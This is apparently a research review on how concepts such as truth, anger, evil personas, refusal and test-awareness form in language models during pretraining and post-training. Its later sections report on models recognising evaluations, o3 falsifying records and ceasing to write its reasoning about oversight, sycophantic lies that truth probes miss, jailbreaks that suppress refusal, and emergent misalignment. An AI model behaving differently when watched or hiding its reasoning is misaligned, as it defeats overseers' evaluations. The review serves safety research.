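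This is weaker support than it seems, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether its statements are true. In "the talks ended without an agreement", the agreement counts as a false event, but the sentence is true. The figures show that events presented as not having happened cluster in the same articles. It is plausible that false claims cluster too, but showing this would require counting them.

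### One hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language to test whether such clustering is enough to produce a truth direction. Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random. No token marks a text as true or false, but the first pair nearly always shows which it is, because a random attribute is rarely correct.

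Knowing the bit helps the model predict the last token. A model that ignores it can do no better than give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time. A model that uses it can be certain after a true pair and spread its bets evenly after a false one. With many possible attributes, the average saving in loss is the binary entropy of $\rho$:

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

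The uncertainty about whether a text is true, measured as entropy, is 1 bit if half the texts are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and 0.01 bits if 99.9% are. The model therefore gains little from tracking truth when falsehoods are rare.

### How stored facts reveal a falsehood

The simplest version of the model has one layer, attention that averages equally over the tokens so far, and a separate axis in its activity for each token as an input ($e$) and as an output ($u$). After training, a subject $x$ followed by an attribute $y$ adds roughly this to the activity, if all the coefficients are set to 1:

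$$-e_x + e_{g^{-1}(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y$$

Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute for $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. For "France, Paris", the sum is $-\text{France} + \text{France} + \text{Paris} - \text{Paris}$, which is zero. For "France, Rome", it is $-\text{France} + \text{Italy} + \text{Paris} - \text{Rome}$. No terms cancel, and the squared length of the sum is 4.

True and false pairs now differ in length, which a linear probe can't generally detect, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate them at this stage. But the model, like most transformers, then normalises its activity by dividing it by its length. At the attribute's position, the activity also contains one unit along the attribute's own axis and one along an axis for "second position", and attention halves the sum above. The squared length is therefore 2 for a true pair and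 3 for a false one. Normalisation reduces the position component from 1 to $1/\sqrt2 = 0.71$ for true pairs and $1/\sqrt3 = 0.58$ for false ones, so a probe that reads only this component separates them perfectly.

Normalisation also makes the model more confident after a true pair, because dividing by a smaller length gives larger scores for the next token. After a false pair, the right answer for the second subject gets the same score as the attribute the first subject should have had.

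### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model, including its attention, on texts about 512 subjects, with 99% of the texts true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point it predicted the correct attribute just as confidently after a false pair as after a true one, although the attribute that follows a false pair is nearly always wrong. Truth became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, and fairly abruptly. By then the model had seen about a million texts, roughly 10,000 of them false. Its confidence in the correct attribute after false pairs fell at about the same time.

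The order makes sense, since a model must store a fact before it can compare an attribute with it. The length of the gap is harder to explain. It grew with the share of true texts, as expected from the shrinking reward, but there is no formula for it yet.

When every text is true, learning to separate true from false doesn't reduce the loss. The mathematical analysis still predicts the same cancelling weights, and the simplest model does learn to separate true pairs from false ones that it has never seen, but the fully trained models don't. This is probably because they also learn where to attend. If all texts are true, the first pair only interferes with predicting the last attribute, and Ravfogel and colleagues show that gradient descent pushes attention away from it. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why attention stays on the first pair when a few texts are false. Presumably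 it stays because attending to the first pair then reduces the loss, but their proof about the weights assumes fixed attention, so it can't confirm this.

### Real sentences and a real training run

The same order appeared in small transformers trained on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people work or which languages they speak. Models with two to nine layers memorised the facts quickly, then came to separate true sentences from false ones, and grew less certain after false sentences. Each model learned only one kind of fact, though, so the experiment can't show whether one direction would separate true from false across several kinds.

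In Llama 3 8B, a fully trained language model, the correct answer in a statement about someone's language was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the model's activity along the truth direction tended to make the correct answer more probable again. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first would probably occur even if falsehoods didn't cluster in the training text, because language models continue all sorts of patterns in their context, including two wrong answers in a row.

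The appendix on Pythia-6.9B is more informative about timing. It tracks three measures across training checkpoints: how often the model completes a fact correctly, how much more uncertain it is after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe detects whether the preceding statements were true. The probe's score (AUC) is the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

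| Step | Facts completed | Extra uncertainty (entropy) | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Truth arrives later than grammar here. A probe could read whether a subject was singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, when the truth probe was still at or below chance. (A score of 0.38 at step 0 also shows how noisy these numbers are.)

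Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases in these results, with a more gradual second phase, but the resemblance is weak. By step 3,000, the model had reached 28% of its final score on facts, and the probe had gained 26% of its final advantage over guessing. By step 20,000, the figures were 75% and 77%. The two measures therefore rose almost together, and only the extra uncertainty clearly kept growing late in training. The researchers suggest that the phases blur because the model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. So the artificial language shows one way a truth direction can form, but it probably forms differently in a large model.

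Probes for truth, unlike probes for sentiment, do little better than chance on a model with random weights. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals and tested them on other statements from the same set. All four scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights. True and false statements use much the same words, so a probe gains little from learning which words go with which label.

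### One truth direction or several?

The Pythia results show when during training truth becomes decodable, but not when its direction becomes aligned across contexts. Studies of this alignment have used fully trained models and have reached conflicting conclusions about its extent.

Probes that detect truth can fail on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on these statements from layer 4 onward, but those from layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all negated statements. For example, they would classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe that ignored the "not" and checked only whether the city and country match would make the same mistake, and the artificial model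 computes only this match. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

This helps explain an earlier finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, summarised in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which depends on whether a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction that flips under negation was about as strong as the one that doesn't at layer 12, the layer the earlier work had analysed, but that the flipping direction faded in later layers. The two dimensions may therefore be a stage in processing a sentence, and less capable models may never move beyond it. In Bao and colleagues' tests, probes trained on affirmative statements beat chance on negated ones for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

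Probes are less reliable when the task changes. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the first probe's direction missed it. But a probe trained on sums with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on statements about cities, which is hard to explain unless the two kinds of truth share something. Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements turned their truth directions almost at right angles to those found without the question, although it also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts.

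Some of the strongest claims against a general truth direction come from studies of whether a model's answer to a question is correct. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on a model's own answers in seven datasets, from trivia to maths problems. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, since two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared the directions for three sets of exam-style questions in two small models and found absolute cosine similarities below 0.15. Each direction came from only 50 questions, which makes it noisy, though probably not noisy enough to explain values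 that low.

Low cosines can mislead, however. Armstrong and colleagues' direction from one set of science questions still beat the models' own answer probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on related subjects, which a truly unrelated direction shouldn't do. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a likely reason. In their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, the activity has 8,192 dimensions but varies mostly along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can agree on those and still have a low cosine because they differ in thousands of dimensions that hardly matter. The paper therefore weights each dimension by how much the activity varies:

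$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\, b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activity on the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

In that study, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. They scored about 0.55 on these lies, and post-training seems to be part of the cause of this failure. A probe trained on all five kinds and sycophantic lies together did well on all of them.

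Ying and colleagues take the joint probe as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones, though they note that a joint probe could just add up several unrelated directions. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven datasets gave about the same result as adding up the seven separate probes. It is fairer to test a probe on a kind of truth left out of its training, and Azizian and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially when they left out the target dataset. The steering results also count against the model using a general direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general one slightly worsened it.

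Models probably represent truth in partly similar ways across different kinds of statements. Their representations of truth for simple facts, definitions and easy sums overlap a good deal, while those for long counts and flattering lies overlap little with them. This makes monitoring difficult, because developers can easily collect labelled facts, but the lies they most want to catch may be of a kind they haven't collected.

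### What a probe counts as true

In the artificial language, the "true" attribute for a subject is the most frequent one. Truth probes on real language models may also fail to separate truth from related properties. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models also switch back and forth during pretraining between following what is true and what merely sounds true.

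A probe might also separate true statements from false ones by their wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that researchers should compare every probe's score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already allow. Garg applied a floor based on the text alone to four well-known probing studies, one of them about truth. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained the results behind others.

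A model might still give true statements more probability than equally frequent false ones if truth is easier to learn. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59%, a modest preference, and smaller models showed none. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got 49%.

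The model then favored the more frequent rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, it preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. Krestnikov measured only outputs, but if a truth direction depends on comparing a statement with what the model has stored, a probe on that model would probably label many of the false solutions true.

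## When harm, emotion, character and awareness of testing become represented

Researchers have tracked how Pythia represents truth throughout pretraining, but there is less evidence about other concepts that matter for safety. Often the evidence is a single comparison between a base model (the model at the end of pretraining) and its post-trained version. Models seem able to write as cruel or flattering characters very early in pretraining. Post-training substantially changes the direction for refusing requests. Base models already distinguish tests from real use to some extent, but models rarely mention tests before post-training.

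The table lists the earliest point at which researchers have shown a model passing each of the four tests. A dash means there appears to be no such result.

| Concept | Decodable | Aligned | Usable | Expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 48–68% of Crystal's training | – | about 68% | before 68% |
| Evil character | – | partly, in the OLMo 3 base model | 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining | 0.22% |
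| Refusing a request | – | – | Llama 3.1 base model | Llama 3.1 base model, sometimes |
| Harmfulness of a request | finished models | – | – | – |
| Being tested | OLMo 3 base model | poorly, in finished models | OLMo 3 base model | OLMo 3 base model, rarely |

No study appears to follow deception or the recognition of harmful requests through pretraining, so both are missing here. Directions for harmfulness in finished models show that the concept formed at some point, but not when.

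### Steering towards anger

She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each CrystalCoder checkpoint on dialogues before testing steering in it, because the original checkpoints can't hold a conversation. Given the message "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore", one of the originals generated an announcement of a new album by a New Zealand band.

To find a direction for anger, the researchers had ChatGPT write short scenarios and paired each one that would make someone angry with one for a different emotion, such as receiving an unexpected compliment. Each text ended by asking for the intensity of the emotion. For each pair, they subtracted one text's activity at the last token from the other's, then took the direction along which these differences varied most. They added 40 times this direction to the activity in the top ten layers, and ChatGPT graded how angry the replies were.

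The grades rose sharply at about 68% of training. Prompting alone produced angry text earlier, but the paper does not report when this began. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and steering towards them was still unconvincing at the end of training.

The researchers tried something similar with right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Early in training, steering towards right answers lowered accuracy. Steering began to help at 65% of training on one set of questions, at 90% on another and only at 98–99% on the other two. They warn that this direction may represent only the model's attempt to answer that kind of question, rather than truth.

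### Why 68% is a shaky date

The sharp rise may come partly from the fixed steering strength. In the finished chat model, steering towards happiness in the top seven layers barely changed the reply, while steering at the same strength in the top 11 layers produced a gushing declaration of friendship. The response to steering therefore has something like a threshold, so steering at a fixed strength could appear to start working suddenly even if the anger direction improved gradually during training. The right strength is also unclear, since the paper gives 40 in its methods section and about 10 for Crystal models in its limitations section.

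She and colleagues also measured how strongly the activity on new scenarios pointed along the anger direction. Before 48% of training, these scores looked like noise in every layer. After 68%, they were high in the upper layers. Larger activity alone would also raise the score, but it wouldn't explain why the direction itself changed abruptly near the checkpoint where steering began to work.

Fine-tuning is harder to rule out. Every checkpoint got the same dialogues, but a weak checkpoint may learn less from them than a strong one, so the date might reflect when brief fine-tuning became enough to produce a steerable chatbot. The amount of fine-tuning is also uncertain. A tenth of the listed dialogues would be about 46 million tokens, but the listed settings imply about half a million tokens.

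General ability also improved around this time. On a set of school science questions, the unmodified checkpoints scored 41.7% at 70% of training and 45.8% at 78%, the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints in the paper's comparison. Something broader than anger may have changed, perhaps the training text. She and colleagues don't list what Crystal trained on at each stage, so their results can't confirm this.

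The grading adds a further bias, because each time ChatGPT saw a steered reply from the fully fine-tuned final model as an example of a score of 10. An earlier checkpoint could have got a low grade just for expressing anger in a different style. The order of the emotions is a bit more reliable than the date, because all six went through the same procedure, but it comes from one model. The researchers repeated the activity scoring on another model, Amber, and saw a similar pattern, but they report no steering dates for it.

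### Cruel and flattering characters

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a much earlier date in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They looked for directions for four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Because base models don't follow instructions well, they described a man called Alex, either as someone who enjoys hurting people or as someone with a strong conscience, and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They used another language model to remove continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. The direction was the difference in average activity between the two remaining groups.

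By 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining, researchers could extract directions that steered the model's output. At 21 billion tokens, when asked how Alex would deal with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote something bland about producing things nobody else could. With steering, it wrote that Alex concluded the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Random directions of the same length had little effect, as did directions extracted from the same texts with the labels shuffled. The real directions had 3 to 10 times as much effect as these controls.

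Steering towards evil was about as effective by 12 billion training tokens as it ever became, but humour barely became steerable in OLMo 3. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the difference arises because cruelty is common online and easy to imitate, whereas humour takes more skill. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often cruelty or humour occurs in the training text.

OLMo 3 trained on so much text that 0.22% of its training is 13 billion tokens. The same number of tokens would be over 4% of Pythia's training, well after most features begin to form there and at a point when a probe could already partly separate true statements from false ones. The 0.22% figure is also only an upper limit on when the character directions became usable, because the method can't extract a direction until the model writes some coherent text that shows the trait. Once extraction was possible, directions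 from checkpoints that seldom produced the trait could steer as strongly as later ones.

The directions kept changing after that, and the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. At that final point, the researchers extracted the evil direction separately from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from stories, and every pair of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Yet each direction made the model more evil in the other two formats, at least on average. The researchers compared the formats only at the end of pretraining, so their results don't show when the directions began to align.

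Evil became steerable at 0.22% of OLMo's pretraining, but anger only at 68% of Crystal's. The gap is large in tokens too, because anger took around ten checkpoint intervals of about 65 billion tokens each. Anger and evil are different concepts, but the methods probably explain much of the gap. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each push to the typical size of the model's activity, which varied a lot during pretraining, while She and colleagues used a fixed size. The OLMo direction came from text the model wrote in character, and the Crystal direction came from scenarios it read. The tests also differed in difficulty, since continuing a story about a cruel man is easier than making a polite chatbot respond angrily. Applying the OLMo procedure to anger in Crystal's checkpoints would show how much of the gap remains.

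### What post-training keeps

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added directions from pretraining to the post-trained OLMo 3 models, and even very early directions still worked. They conclude that pretraining creates these characters and post-training only strengthens or weakens them. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, reduced the effect of steering towards impoliteness. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell only with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

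The evidence does not quite support this conclusion. A direction that still works after post-training shows that something from pretraining survived, but post-training may also have added something new. In a second model, Apertus 8B, evil directions taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version, although those for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly worked.

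Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models on knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence. To locate knowledge, they copied activity at one token and layer from a true statement into a false one and checked whether the model now called the false statement true. The tokens and layers where this worked were nearly identical before and after post-training. Activity copied from a base model almost always worked in its post-trained version too, but activity copied from the post-trained model often failed in the base model, so post-training had added something.

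The truth direction carried over almost unchanged from the Llama 3.1 8B base model to the final model. On statements about cities, a probe from the base model classified the final model's activity correctly 95.9% of the time, slightly better than the final model's own probe at 94.7%. The base model's direction worked as well for steering as the final model's own.

Refusal was different. Du and colleagues took the difference in a model's activity between harmful and harmless requests, chose the token position and layer where it affected refusals most, and added it to the model's activity while the model answered harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model then refused. Without steering, all three refused 1% or less.

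| Source of the direction | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 85 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned model | – | 100 | 98 |
| Final model | – | – | 100 |

The base model's refusal direction hardly worked in the final model. When the researchers removed it from the final model, the model also still refused 95% of harmful requests, compared with 1% when they removed the final model's own direction. They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version is of limited use afterwards.

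That is right for the final model, but 85% in the fine-tuned model isn't a failure. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests before any intervention, so pretraining had already produced some refusal. What happens to the base model's direction seems to depend on the particular post-training. Separate groups trained the fine-tuned and final models from the same base, so the first is not an earlier stage of the second. Yet the fine-tuned model's direction worked almost perfectly in the final model. Either both kinds of post-training strengthened something that the base direction had missed, or similar training examples produced similar directions in both models.

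To study confidence, Du and colleagues compared entropy neurons in base and post-trained models. These neurons make a model more or less sure of its next word without changing which word it ranks highest. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain why post-training changes confidence. The comparison also doesn't show when a model comes to represent its own uncertainty.

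### Recognising harm and refusing it

Harm and refusal have separate directions, so the point in training when a model starts refusing can't be used to date when it starts recognising harm. *HARC* (2026) measured both directions in Llama 3.1 8B and found that their similarity varied from layer to layer and was lowest in the late layers. Four other model families had a similar structure. The paper suggests that some successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is still present. If so, a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it.

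A model that can write about an evil character, such as a man who steals from his neighbour, may not recognise that a question about chemicals is dangerous. The OLMo experiments did not test whether it could.

Refusal may not emerge at a single point in training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tracked refusal directions through one method of safety training and found several, which appeared at different stages. In each of three finished models, four to six of these directions could still make the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests when each was added alone. The method is unusual, so ordinary post-training may produce fewer. The only evidence of how refusal develops during pretraining seems to be a chart by She and colleagues of how strongly Crystal's activity pointed along a refusal direction. They say the chart resembles their charts for emotions,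 but they don't say when the direction emerged and didn't steer the model with it.

### Telling a test from real use

A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere, which would make safety evaluations misleading. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a representation of the difference between tests and real use in six open models, including OLMo 3 at the end of pretraining and after each stage of post-training. They computed a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then checked whether this direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

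It did so moderately well, with an AUC above 0.7 for every model at the best layer. The OLMo 3 base models already made the distinction, supervised fine-tuning made it clearer, and later stages changed little. The direction in the base models had a cosine similarity of 0.72 (7B) or 0.83 (32B) with the direction after post-training, so it carried over better than the refusal direction did. Among the post-trained versions, the cosine similarity was at least 0.998.

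This may not be awareness. Picking the best of many layers inflates the result, especially since some OLMo layers scored below chance. Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length, which can mislead a probe. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), a standard probe classified over 94% of real-use prompts as tests when they were in a benchmark's format. Training on pairs that separated format from purpose did recover a signal for purpose, so probes can detect more than format.

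The same problem affects models' answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models judge whether conversations came from tests. Instruction tuning raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. But on prompts that separated format from purpose, the AUC of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. At least in that model, the apparent ability to recognize tests was mostly recognition of their format.

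Heidari and colleagues also used their direction to steer the models. Steering towards "evaluator" made the models mention being tested more often, even in the base versions. In the 7B model, this effect grew at each stage of post-training. The abstract reports this as a general result, but in the 32B model the effect was strongest in the base version. Because the direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, steering may simply have made the models talk about evaluators.

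### When models start mentioning tests

Changes over training are better documented for stated awareness of testing than for anything inside the network. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints 444 harmful or adversarial requests and had another model flag any reasoning that considered whether this was a test. About 1.2% of the written reasoning did so at the end of pretraining. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after DPO, and rose by about half during reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

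Mentions of tests rose during fine-tuning because OLMo 3 was learning to imitate answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned tests in 21% of its answers to a sample of safety requests. The fall after DPO is harder to explain. Preferred answers mentioned tests 8% of the time and rejected ones 1.6%, which should have encouraged such remarks. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model was still imitating preferred answers, most of which don't mention tests, but as a reader pointed out, DPO depends on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Some of the flagged remarks only expressed a suspicion that a user was testing the AI's limits, which is reasonable when someone is attempting a jailbreak.

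Reinforcement learning can increase these remarks even without training on safety tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, while it was being trained only for capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while in capability tests it stayed at zero. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because in one test scenario the model reasoned more and more about how someone might check or grade it while the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

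Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Stated awareness of being tested increased over the training of Claude Opus 4.5, according to its system card, as quoted in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The rate is significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, according to Anthropic's system card (2026), and the model's internal representations appear largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour. The Sonnet 5 results describe the finished model, so they don't show whether the internal distinction formed in pretraining or later.

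A model's writing is a poor guide to what it represents. Across all six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the direction's score for a prompt had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test in its answer. Safety training makes a model's writing harder to interpret. In a scenario that tempted o3 to falsify records, written reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between late capability training and release, and misbehaviour almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. A good probe might show which happened, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that the best of ten probes had a median AUC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions made from contrasting prompts, like the one Heidari and colleagues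 used, had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56.

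## Whether a concept stays once it has formed

Knowing when a concept first forms is of little use if the model later loses it. Language models improve fairly steadily on ordinary tests, but when a shallow pattern competes with the real task, a model can succeed at one checkpoint, fail at the next and then succeed again. Models whose training differs only in the random seed can also generalise very differently, even if they predict text about equally well.

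### Six tests with a tempting wrong answer

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues followed OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) through pretraining. They wrote six tests in which following a shallow pattern gives one answer and doing the real task gives another.

| Test | What the model sees | Shallow answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
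| Flipped labels | Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Equations whose answer is always 83, then a different one | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| True or plausible | Obviously true or false claims, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
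| Intuition | A bat and a ball cost 110 cents, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Persona | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then questions about that person | None defined | The person's name, or their doctor's |

On one version of the successive-answers test, OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call these swings mode-hopping and found them in both model families, even after trillions of tokens. Smaller models sometimes looked more stable only because they kept following the shallow pattern. For example, when the test used letter-counting questions with repeated answers, OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% throughout pretraining.

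In the persona test, one set of facts described Adolf Hitler without naming him, for example by giving his dog's name. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo 3 32B named him about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There were only five questions per person, so a change on one question could move the score by 20 points or more.

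The models also switched between judging what is true and judging what sounds true. The examples in the prompt fit both readings because the true ones also sound true. A low score therefore shows which reading the model followed, but the model might still be able to tell surprising truths from falsehoods. In Pythia-6.9B, a truth probe's score rose steadily during training, but the last two checkpoints compared were about 170 billion tokens apart, so the comparison could easily have missed a brief fall.

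The swings also appeared after fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different OLMo 3 checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. They suggest that the underlying representations might break and recover during pretraining. The results may also vary just because emergent misalignment is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the fine-tuning data. Wen and colleagues used the same data for every checkpoint, but an effect this sensitive might also depend on small differences in the starting weights.

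### What doesn't explain the swings

Noisy testing is an unlikely explanation. Wen and colleagues averaged each result over four random draws of the examples in the prompt, and the same models scored steadily on ten ordinary datasets. Undertraining is also unlikely, since the models had trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of text that a standard rule gives for their size.

Accuracy can exaggerate a small change, because an answer becomes wrong as soon as the alternative is slightly more probable. The swings remained when the researchers used the difference between the two answers' probabilities instead. Probabilities can also change quickly, though. If $m$ is the right answer's score minus the shallow answer's, and there are no other answers, the right answer has probability

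$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

This is 80% when $m$ is 1.4 and 20% when $m$ is −1.4. A moderate shift in the balance between two answers could therefore look like a collapse. Plotting $m$ itself would show how abrupt the change is.

The swings might also come from the weights fluctuating during training. When the researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step, its answers barely changed, even with a high learning rate. This rules out fluctuations from one step to the next, but slower ones are still possible, because 20 billion tokens would be nearly 10,000 steps at Pythia's batch size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints, which should smooth out fluctuations, made the swings smaller but didn't remove them. Theory predicts a gradual loss of alignment after an early peak, but that wouldn't explain the swings, because it wouldn't reverse within 40 billion tokens.

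### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues think the cause is limited capacity. In their account, the parts of the network that solve the real task compete for capacity with parts that learned shallow patterns early on, and recent training data determines which parts prevail. This would explain why larger models solve the real task more often and hop mainly on harder problems. The account is still a conjecture, because none of the experiments identified the competing parts or measured how much capacity they use.

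The role of recent data is also puzzling, because OLMo 3's pretraining data was randomly shuffled. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 20 billion tokens contain about 20 million of them. A type of document that makes up 0.1% of the data would appear about 20,000 times, and that count would typically vary by only 0.7% by chance. Either much rarer documents matter, or the model is very sensitive to small differences in the data.

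One experiment does support an effect of data. The researchers continued training a 32B checkpoint on text that had pushed the original run either towards the real task or towards the shallow pattern. Each choice of text stabilised the model in the intended direction, while with randomly chosen text it kept switching between the two. The experiment was small and used a single test, and data could have this effect whether or not capacity is the limit.

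The word "mode" is also mostly wrong as a description of a whole checkpoint. On flipped labels, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic tasks. Results on paraphrases of the same reviews rose and fell together, so the swings seem to depend on the particular shallow cues in a prompt. Correlations were higher in larger models, which may therefore be closer to having a single mode.

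### Choosing a checkpoint

If checkpoints differ this much, the last one may not be the best starting point for post-training. Wen and colleagues compared two checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done worse.

After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The researchers had also tried reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning quickly became shorter. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned both checkpoints on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tested whether the safety training held up when someone else wrote the beginning of the model's answer. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one scored 21%.

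The 4.5-trillion checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint and the one after the next training stage. Further training improved performance on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data, but not this wider generalisation. The 4.5-trillion checkpoint also beat the few nearby checkpoints the researchers tried, which makes it less likely that the original result came from a lucky choice of two checkpoints. But a handful of checkpoints from one run is too few to show how reliably the six tests would pick a good one.

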